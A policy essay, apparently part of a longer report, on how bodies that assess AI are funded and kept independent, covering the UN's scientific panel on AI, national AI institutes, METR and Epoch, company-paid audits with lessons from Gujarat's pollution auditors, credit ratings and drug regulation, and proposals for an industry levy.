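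The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is a closer comparison. It too pays UN salaries, borrows experts and equipment from governments, and depends on the states it inspects for access, so in-kind dependence is an old problem. But the IAEA's task is more stable. It has long treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and plutonium's physical properties do not change, so a good detector stays useful. A body that tests AI may have to replace its tests several times during one budget period.

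The IAEA also has a legal right to inspect, within limits. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. The agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, publicly condemned the decision, so other governments knew that the inspections had weakened. When an AI company quietly shortens a voluntary test, a safety institute has no inspection agreement to cite, and it may stay silent in the hope of testing the company's next model.

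## Who pays for the UN scientific panel on AI and the government AI institutes

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise published research. The panel runs no tests and cannot inspect anyone, so it resembles the evidence panel that would cost about $4 million a year in the illustrative budgets. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 for three years. They must write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and they may add shorter briefs.

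### Unpaid members and borrowed staff

Panel members receive no pay, according to Sorbonne University's *Open Call for candidates*, which repeated the UN's advertisement. Their employers therefore bear much of the cost. In the three months before its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel met in person for three days and held more than 60 online meetings. If each member gave a tenth of a working year, their combined time would equal that of four full-time specialists, worth about $600,000 a year at the salaries in the illustrative budget.

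Some of these employers have a stake in the findings. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists a research director at Meta and a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank that develops AI models. The panel's founding resolution allows no more than two members from the same employer and excludes UN staff but not employees of AI companies.

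The EU has stricter rules than the UN on experts' ties to AI companies. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise on general-purpose AI models, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The AI Act requires them to be independent of AI developers. The UN panel includes people who know how companies build their models, but their ties to those companies raise some doubt about whether their advice will be impartial.

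Governments also fund panel members' research. *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN's new expert panel*, published by the Canadian development agency IDRC, reports that three members are partners in a programme the agency runs with the British foreign ministry. Neither Canada nor Britain is among the panel's named donors. Most academics depend on such grants, so this is no sign of improper influence, but a list of the panel's donors shows only part of the funding that supports its members.

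The staff are mostly on loan too. The preliminary report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the secretariat, and the other 12 work for the UN University, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and three other parts of the UN system.

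### "Within existing resources"

The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks the secretary-general to support it "within existing resources and mandates". In UN budgeting, this means that member states assign a task without adding money for it, so the secretariat has to move staff and funds from other work or find donors.

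Members sometimes estimate the costs they ask the secretariat to absorb. When they considered a 21-member panel on the effects of nuclear war in 2024, the secretary-general submitted *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39*. The Assembly's budget committee then listed $61,400 in extra costs for experts, outside contractors and information technology, and asked the secretariat to try to cover them from its existing budget, according to a United Nations text. The resolution on the AI panel gives no cost estimate.

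By the time the panel was ready to start, the UN was cutting posts and expected to run out of cash in July 2026, the month the panel was due to present its first report. In February, a journalist asked Guterres how a system with no money would support the panel. He replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", and that he expected member states to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules.

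He was right that he could find donors. But in the preliminary report, the secretariat thanks them as partners without whom the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". If the secretariat meant this literally, the UN's existing resources were not enough to support the panel's work.

Voluntary funding made the panel less exposed to governments that opposed it, though donors can stop giving at any time. The United States opposed the panel, and one of its representatives said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, according to the Inquirer. If members had put the panel on the regular budget, the United States would have owed 22 per cent of its cost while already deep in arrears. A separate budget line would also have given hostile governments a chance to remove it, as Russia and Cuba tried to do with human rights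 posts.

The resolution invites voluntary contributions from states, companies, financial institutions and foundations, and says that these contributions should be public. An early draft (United Nations, 2025) invited the same contributions without requiring disclosure, and a later draft (United Nations, 2025) added the wording on transparency.

### Four names and no amounts

The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy created by eBay's founder. It describes their contributions as "financial and in-kind", but the list gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't show which donors gave money and which lent staff or premises.

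The published list of the panel's four donors doesn't give amounts, so an outsider can't calculate how much the panel depends on any one of them. Suppose it needs $4 million a year. If each donor gives $1 million and one leaves, the panel loses a quarter of its income and could probably carry on with fewer meetings. If one gives $3.7 million and the others $100,000 each, losing the largest donor would end the panel's work within weeks unless it had reserves.

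*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), published a week after the report, is the fullest criticism of these arrangements. They say that naming donors does not manage their influence, and they find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth pay for a body that warns about the concentration of AI power. They also stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

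The critics also have connections, which they and their publisher disclosed. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Neither connection weakens the argument, and the disclosures let readers judge that for themselves. The critics are asking the panel to disclose its connections too.

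The list of donors is partly reassuring. According to the panel's report, companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. Neither government is a donor. Germany, Japan and Spain have AI industries to promote, but less to lose from a harsh finding about the most advanced models. A gift from a leading developer's home government would be more worrying, even if it came with fewer conditions.

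### Pooled money and a firewall

Two of Tucker and colleagues' five proposals concern money and staff. They want the panel to publish the amounts and conditions of all gifts, along with each member's interests, and to have a standing committee that can exclude members from topics where they have a conflict of interest. They also want governments to replace national donations earmarked for particular work with ring-fenced or pooled contributions, and to build a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat.

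Pooling would stop a donor from paying for specific work, such as a brief on a subject it had picked. It would do less to reduce the panel's reliance on a few donors, because each of four contributors would still be hard to replace. Three of the current four are also wealthy democracies with similar interests. The panel would gain more if a dozen governments contributed, including some developing countries, even in small amounts. Nobody has published the terms of the existing gifts, so the money may already be pooled.

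The case for a firewall rests on the digital office's other interests. The office has its own policy mandate and also raises the panel's money, and the secretariat list shows two of its staff under "Fundraising & Logistics". It also seeks gifts for its other projects. The McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* records $1 million in 2025 for blueprints for AI centres, and a United Nations budget paper proposed giving the office more regular funding. A brief that criticised a donor's favourite AI project could therefore cost the office money, even if that donor had never supported the panel.

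Oweke reports that member states did not want the digital office to run the secretariat. They knew that UN agencies competed for shrinking donations and lobbied governments to expand their mandates, so they wrote a resolution that drew on the whole UN system instead. The office became coordinator anyway, although staff from other agencies joined it.

The UN argues that the secretariat has no say over the science. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat provides logistical, administrative and other support at the panel's request, and the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. As UN experts on mission, they have promised not to take instructions from any government.

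The staffing arrangements give these assurances some support. Three people from the UN University help edit and draft the text. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, so the digital office can set their deadlines but isn't supposed to tell them what to write. This partly protects the panel's independence, and the protection would be stronger if the panel also controlled who filled these posts and for how long.

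The critics are too hard on the panel when they call it unclear whether states filter what it publishes. The resolution gives states no vote on the text, and members say they had full discretion over what to include. IPCC authors have much less freedom, because they have to negotiate their summaries line by line with government delegates.

The critics have a stronger case about members' interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose their interests when they are nominated, and members to keep disclosing them after appointment, but it doesn't provide for public access to the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' interests, while the IPCC keeps disclosures confidential and has a committee review them. The panel could cite the IPCC to defend confidentiality, but it would then need to show that somebody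 reviews the disclosures and can act on them.

Governments also didn't say who should write such rules. Oweke explains that they could not agree on principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's chairs to devise its procedures. He also recalls that developing countries wanted a modest formal link between governments and the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Three richer countries now help to pay for the panel on terms that other governments can't see, whereas a formal link would at least have been open to every member state.

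Two further criticisms concern the panel's choice of questions. Tucker and colleagues note that the report gives more space to advanced models and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint, that the report promotes a rapid spread of AI that would depend on investment by the same large companies. He too thinks the panel's claims to independence need more support. Since the critics see different biases in the same report, it is hard to attribute either to the donors, but the panel could answer both criticisms by explaining how it chose its topics.

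The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI during a review at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The panel will present its next annual report in May, before that review, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Members' terms run until 2029, but the panel isn't guaranteed to last that long. The resolution doesn't rule out second terms, which would require the secretary-general's recommendation and the Assembly's vote.

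Tucker and colleagues raise one problem that neither pooling nor a firewall would solve. The panel warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. It has little choice, because its mandate is to summarise existing research and it has no budget for tests. Unless universities and non-profit groups can afford to test the best models, the panel's independent evidence will have to come mostly from government institutes.

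### Four government institutes

Britain, the United States, the EU and Singapore have set up their institutes in quite different ways:

| Institute | Funding | Length of commitment | Legal status | Who can change its task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | About £66 million a year | A promise in 2023 to keep funding level for the rest of the decade, if the institute showed it was needed | Part of the science ministry | Ministers |
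| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (United States) | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | One year at a time | Part of a Commerce Department agency | The commerce secretary, within limits set by Congress |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million to start with | Within an EU budget framework that ends in 2027 | Part of the European Commission, with tasks under the AI Act | EU legislators for tasks in the Act, the Commission for the rest |
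| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million for its host centre, announced in 2022 | A fixed sum | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | The government agencies that fund it |

The figures are not strictly comparable. The EU AI Office also promotes the use of AI and enforces the law, and it has offered outside contractors about €9 million for technical help with safety. The Singapore money was for a centre working on digital trust, which the government designated as its AI safety institute only in 2024. Still, the British institute has roughly eight times the annual funding of the American one, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

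Britain's promise of level funding survived a change of government in 2024. It was not binding, and any later minister could use the condition about need to drop it, but it gave the institute a better basis for hiring than the annual vote in Congress that the American institute has to wait for.

None of the four is legally independent of its government. The EU AI Office comes closest to having a protected task, because only the European Parliament and the member states' ministers, acting on a Commission proposal, can remove the Commission's power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission, however, decides how many people the office employs and which cases it pursues, so it can still slow the work. It also negotiates trade with the United States, whose companies the office regulates.

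Singapore put its institute in a university, which gives researchers some independence from officials. But the government agencies that fund the centre also decided what it would become, so that independence depends on how the agencies use their influence.

### What the renamings changed

In February 2025 Britain's science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It kept its funding, but the government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the interior ministry to study the criminal use of AI.

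Much of the institute's work already concerned weapons and cyberattacks, so the new name partly described what its staff were doing. They also kept some freedom to interpret their remit, and studied political persuasion, which can be a security risk but is very different from chemical weapons. In December 2025, institute researchers and academic colleagues published a study of how well chatbots change people's political opinions, based on experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain.

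The American change went further. President Biden's administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. In early 2025, after President Trump took office, the agency removed references to AI safety and fairness from its instructions to the institute's outside researchers and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

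Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024, before the change, and $10 million in fiscal 2026, after it. Adjusted for inflation, this is a cut, but one far too small to explain the new direction.

The new instructions soon affected what the centre studied. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told the centre to evaluate Chinese models, including for signs of Communist Party censorship. In September the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. That finding may well be right, and the centre also kept testing American models under voluntary agreements with the companies, but the government had decided that the centre would publish the weaknesses of Chinese models first.

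In both countries the government changed what its institute worked on while leaving its budget almost untouched. A minister who can instruct a body directly doesn't need to threaten its funding. The United States, by contrast, had to threaten to leave the International Energy Agency because one member can't give the agency orders. A ten-year funding promise would protect a government institute from cuts, but ministers could still direct its work, which is easier than threatening its funding.

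Two renamings within four months are a small sample, and both governments wanted to attract AI investment at the time. Low funding also affects what an institute does. The American centre has about a tenth of what its supporter in Congress thinks it will need, so it has to leave many models and risks untested whatever its mandate allows, and nobody has to announce which ones.

Separate legal status would make redirecting an institute slower and more visible. Kyle seemed to accept this in November 2024, when he said he would make the British institute a more independent, arm's-length body. Three months later, while it was still part of his ministry, he changed its name and remit without a vote in Parliament. If the institute had been established by statute, he might have needed a vote, and he would have had to defend dropping bias as a subject of its work to people who could block the change.

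### A network without a budget

The governments of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, together with the European Commission's AI Office, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Members could in principle protect each other's institutes by sharing work. The network has no treaty, no dues and no permanent secretariat with its own income. Members pay for their own staff, travel and share of joint tests, and one member coordinates the network.

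At the launch, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The US planned to give its share through USAID, its foreign aid agency, which the next administration dismantled in 2025. South Korea promised its share over four years. The contrast fits the pattern of gifts to the IPCC, where the length of a promise mattered less than whether the donor's politics stayed the same.

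The United States first chaired the network. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had, and Britain became coordinator. The arrangement is fragile because a government can withdraw its staff at any time, but if one host loses interest, another can take over without renegotiating a budget. The network can't commission a test that none of its members wants to pay for.

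### The International AI Safety Report

Britain also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on the risks of advanced AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The interim edition of May 2024 lists a UK government secretariat, hosted by the AI Safety Institute, and a member of Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The AI Safety Institute has also hosted the secretariat for later editions.

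British taxpayers pay for most of the people who organise the report, so its funding is more concentrated than the UN panel's. The rules on content offset some of the risk to its independence. Governments nominate members of a panel that advises the chair but doesn't approve the text, and the authors have had full discretion over what they write.

Any British influence on the report would most likely show in its choice of subjects. The 2025 edition had a section on bias in AI systems. The 2026 edition, published a year after the British institute stopped focusing on bias, had no such section and concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable models. There was a good reason to narrow the scope, because the field had grown and the new UN panel was going to cover a wider range of subjects. The timing is consistent with British influence but doesn't establish it.

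The UN panel could provide a check on the British-hosted report, since different governments pay for it and it answers to a different institution. But Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. He is among the most cited scientists in the field, so the two bodies could easily have chosen him independently. Still, his role in both makes agreement between the two reports weaker confirmation than their separate funding would suggest.

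## Payment by the companies being assessed

Leading AI developers have much more money than the public bodies and non-profit groups that examine their models, so it seems natural to make the developers pay for the assessments. How this affects an assessor's independence depends largely on who chooses the assessor.

A company can hire its own assessor, as it hires accountants to audit its books. Suppose an assessor earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would reduce the assessor's chance of being rehired from 90 to 50 per cent. Writing that report would cost the assessor an expected $800,000 in the next year alone.

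When a company pays a fixed fee to a public regulator, the regulator loses no income by making a harsh decision, because the fee doesn't depend on the outcome and the company can't take its business elsewhere. The industry can still lobby over the size of the fee and what the regulator must do in return. Under a levy, companies pay into a fund whose managers assign and pay the assessors. Assessors then have to satisfy those managers to get more work, so the companies' best chance of influence is to gain control of the fund.

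### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to commission yearly environmental audits and chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator tested a different system for two years.

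The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

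Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had made them up.

Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the legal standard. The plants they audited also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its heaviest penalties for extreme cases.

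Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system but continued to file false readings at the others, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The trial can't show how much of this came from the change in payment, because the researchers also changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor was paid and whether anyone checked the results, all for the same plants. Back-checks might have worked even if plants had kept paying their auditors directly. Central payment might have failed without back-checks, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee can save effort by inventing readings.

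Separating the effects of central payment and back-checks would have required four groups of plants: one with central payment, one with back-checks, one with both and one with neither. Each group would have had only about 118 plants, so the estimates would have been less precise. The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, so comparing the two years gives a hint about its effect. But by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real.

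The regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. The brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes the study's influence partly to the researchers, who kept promoting the findings to Indian agencies. The brief comes from 3ie, an organisation that promotes the evaluation of development policy.

AI assessors could copy the back-checks by having a second team repeat a sample of tests on the same version of a model. If the teams disagreed, it would be harder to decide who was right than it is with a chimney, whose emissions can be measured and compared with a legal limit. The result of an AI test can depend on how many attempts the tester pays for.

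### Drug approvals and credit ratings

A company that applies to sell a new drug in the United States pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about $4.7 million if the application includes clinical data. Congress introduced these fees in 1992 because reviews were slow. The fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. Some regulators rely on industry even more. In 2022 the journalist Maryanne Demasi reported in the BMJ that industry fees supplied 89 per cent of the European Medicines Agency's budget and 96 per cent of the Australian regulator's.

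Drug companies together influence how the FDA works, although no company can buy an approval with the fee it pays. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry. One goal is to decide on 90 per cent of standard new-drug applications within about ten months of accepting them for review.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a review deadline were later more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed this using their own data. Also in 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had led to the loss of at most 56,000. Both studies are mainly about the speed of review, and Congress could have set the same deadlines for a tax-funded agency,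 although in practice the deadlines were part of a bargain with the companies that pay.

Fixed fees protect a regulator's independence much less if companies can choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision charged fees to the American savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone provided more than a tenth of the office's income. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form so that this office would supervise it instead of a rival agency. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later. Lax supervision had several causes, but the office had a financial reason to keep its largest banks and attract new ones.

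Credit-rating agencies are closer to the auditors in Gujarat, because the companies and governments that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings by subscription. In 1970 Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974.

John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied the effect of payment by comparing bond ratings from before and after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or carried more risk, where the agency had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

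This study isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat trial does, because nobody introduced back-checks at the same time. But Standard & Poor's chose when to change its payment model, and other things may have affected its ratings in those years. A higher rating is also not necessarily wrong.

Many credit ratings were badly wrong before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Mistaken assumptions about house prices contributed to these errors, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same assumptions. In 2010 Congress told the financial regulator to study a system in which a public body would choose which agency rated each security. The regulator did the study but never introduced the system.

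### What METR accepts

METR refuses payment from the companies whose models it tests and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. It relies on donations, apart from a small contract to give technical help to the EU AI Office. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute.

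The ban on employees' money is stricter than METR's earlier policy. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She also wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring as pay at AI companies rose. METR's *Updates* has since reported commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

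METR does accept in-kind support. Companies give it model access and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text in which they measure model use. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

METR's need for access has affected its work even when companies do not pay it. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report acknowledges that the need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise, including a "silent exit option" for participants. METR also removed some supporting details without noting each removal. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, but METR did not ask for their approval.

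OpenAI funded Epoch AI's original FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used the problems improperly, but because Epoch had agreed to keep the funding confidential, readers couldn't judge the arrangement for themselves.

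Donations make an organization dependent on its donors rather than on the companies it assesses. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists an October 2026 gift of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder. Few other donors could replace a gift of that size.

Philanthropic money may also have links to the industry, so a ban on company money can't exclude every donor who would gain if a developer did well. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round. The grants don't break METR's rules, because Tallinn is not an employee of an AI company, and he has long supported research on AI risks.

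### The case for donors and governments

Bollinger and colleagues propose funding an international monitoring body mainly through philanthropy. Foundations can plan further ahead than elected governments, and they don't have a national industry to protect. A group of donors already supports AI safety, so the body could start work without waiting for a treaty or a law.

Their proposal acknowledges several weaknesses. Voters can't remove a foundation's trustees, and a small group of donors may share the same assumptions about which AI risks matter. Most of the available money comes from the United States, with Britain second, so the body might neglect problems that seem less urgent in those countries. Donors elsewhere could bring other political interests. The proposal therefore calls for limits on the share of funding that any one funder or region may provide. It also counts company money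 that passes through another foundation as company money.

Governments would contribute jointly through existing international organisations, which would give the body more legitimacy and make it less dependent on any one country. But government payments can be uncertain, as the UN's recent cash crisis shows. A body funded by both governments and foundations would be safer, unless both cut their support at the same time.

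### Who would choose the auditors?

State legislation such as Illinois's SB 315 can make outside audits of AI developers mandatory instead of voluntary. But if developers can choose and pay their own auditors, they can still look for lenient ones, as Gujarat's plants did when audits were required by law. To prevent that, a law would have to let a public body assign auditors or at least inspect their work.

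The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors. But it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it cannot force a company to accept or pay for an auditor it does not want.

That month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) welcomes this but argues that working inside a company and having the right to publish do not make an evaluator a supervisor. It calls for evaluators to have independent funding, a fixed procedure for escalating concerns, and the power to stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level.

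METR has done short exercises of this kind. One of its staff spent three weeks testing how well Anthropic monitors its AI agents, and a similar team later did the same at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses in both companies' systems. If METR supplied permanent evaluators for free, donors would pay to supervise some of the world's most valuable companies.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor's fee should not depend on its findings. They consider this rule insufficient, because the auditor may still hope for another contract or continued access. Several of them work for organisations that could become auditors, including METR, so they have a stake in how the market develops.

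Another common safeguard limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, often to 10 or 15 per cent. With clients paying equal fees, an AI auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent, and ten for a 10 per cent limit. Brundage and colleagues recognise that there may not be enough leading developers for this. They suggest that auditors could also work for other AI companies, or that the limit may need to be higher.

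Even a strict limit on the share of a firm's revenue that comes from one client may not protect its independence. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million, about half of it for work other than auditing. This was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, so the partners who dealt with Enron had much more to lose than the firm's overall accounts suggested.

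Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers:

| Who would pay | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | Their losses stop at the policy limit |
| A pool run by a regulator | The developer need not choose the auditor | Governments can direct or weaken the regulator |
| Businesses using AI in high-stakes work | They want to know whether a system is reliable | They may care little about harm to other people |
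| The whole industry, through a levy | No developer pays its own auditor directly | Companies may seek control of the fund |

Insurers have a reason to fund safety assessments because they need accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion, and it may exclude the worst risks altogether. Insurers could therefore pay for useful checks on ordinary failures while leaving the most serious dangers unexamined.

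Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well these alternatives work and do not recommend any of them. They call for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026, before the auditing industry grows much larger.

### How a levy could work

If AI developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million, enough to run two of the $50 million testing institutes in the illustrative budgets. A developer with revenue of $40 billion would pay $40 million, and one with $1 billion would pay $1 million.

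Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that participating companies pay into a pooled fund for the evaluators who would work inside those companies. A small independent body would administer the fund and judge the companies' public answers about who controls their AI systems. Companies and large investors would pay for this body through a levy. They would commit two years of funding before it published its first judgement, and no contributor could provide more than 20 per cent of its funding. Funders would not see judgements before publication, except that a company could read and respond to the one about itself. Companies under review would have no seat on the body.

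The 20 per cent limit works badly in an industry with few companies. Suppose five developers have revenues of $40 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion. If they are the only contributors, each has to provide exactly a fifth of the money. At a maximum rate of 0.1 per cent of revenue, the smallest can pay only $5 million, so the fund can't raise more than $25 million. Adding investors, as the proposal does, would make the limit easier to meet. The limit is less necessary if the law makes payment compulsory, because the largest company can't threaten to stop paying.

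A levy on revenue makes a body's income depend on the industry's growth. If revenue falls from $100 billion to $60 billion, a 0.1% levy raises $60 million instead of $100 million, although the body still has to test the models. If revenue grows quickly, the body may become reluctant to publish anything that could slow it down. Growth may also fail to cover rising costs. If revenue doubled every year from $100 billion while a $15 million computing bill tripled, the bill would exceed the entire levy in the sixth year.

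The body could avoid some of this by setting its budget first and then dividing the cost among companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, does this by charging listed companies according to their market value. If the budget were $100 million, AI developers would pay 0.1 per cent of their combined revenue in a good year, when it was $100 billion, and about 0.17 per cent if revenue fell to $60 billion.

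A levy on revenue could miss a company that trains a dangerous model before it has any revenue, or publishes one for free. A charge on the computing used for training would cover such companies earlier, but they would have to report that use honestly, and some academic projects might need an exemption.

### Collecting the money across borders

The EU already charges large online platforms for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act. Each platform's fee can be up to 0.05 per cent of its provider's worldwide net income, even if the provider is based outside the EU. Meta and TikTok challenged the charge, and in 2025 an EU court ruled that the European Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set out how it calculates the fee. The court gave the Commission time to correct this and did not reject the idea of a fee.

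An AI levy could use the same power over companies that want to sell in a large market, but it should not be based on net income, because a developer that spends heavily and makes a loss would pay nothing. If the EU collected the levy, EU institutions would control the money, so an international body would still need an agreement on how to receive it.

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds are a more international model. Companies in member countries pay if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Governments report how much oil each company received, and the companies pay the funds directly, so a government can't redirect the money to its own budget. It can still weaken the system by failing to report these amounts.

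The United States does not belong to the oil funds and has its own scheme. An AI levy without American companies would miss most of the leading developers. The US government has threatened countries that supported a charge on shipping emissions, which suggests that it might also resist a foreign levy on one of its most important industries.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies could begin with a contract. This would avoid the need to negotiate a treaty, but a company could leave when an evaluator tried to stop a valuable project, or move the work to a country where the contract does not apply. Until a law requires payment, a levy set up this way is a pooled fund of voluntary contributions.

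A legislature can end even a compulsory levy. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting oversight board and transfer its duties to another regulator. The proposal failed in the Senate for procedural reasons.

### Why the companies should pay

The companies profit from the systems that need checking, so it seems unfair to make taxpayers or charities pay for the checks. Also, when an assessor refuses company money and uses donations to check a rich developer, it can't spend those donations on research that no company would fund, such as tests of freely available models whose makers have little money.

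The evidence from Gujarat and from credit ratings doesn't rule out making companies pay, because in both cases the assessed company also chose its assessor. A levy can separate payment from that choice, although companies might still expect something in return. Drug companies have gained a formal role in negotiating the FDA's goals, and AI developers could ask for shorter tests or limits on what evaluators may examine. The law could let developers comment publicly on costs and technical problems while leaving the choice of assessors, questions and publication dates to the fund.

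Asking each company to pay for its own audit would also favour the largest companies. A $2 million audit is trivial for a developer with $40 billion in revenue, but it would take a fifth of the revenue of a developer with $10 million. Under a 0.1 per cent levy on revenue, the smaller company would pay $10,000, and the fund could pay for the same audit.
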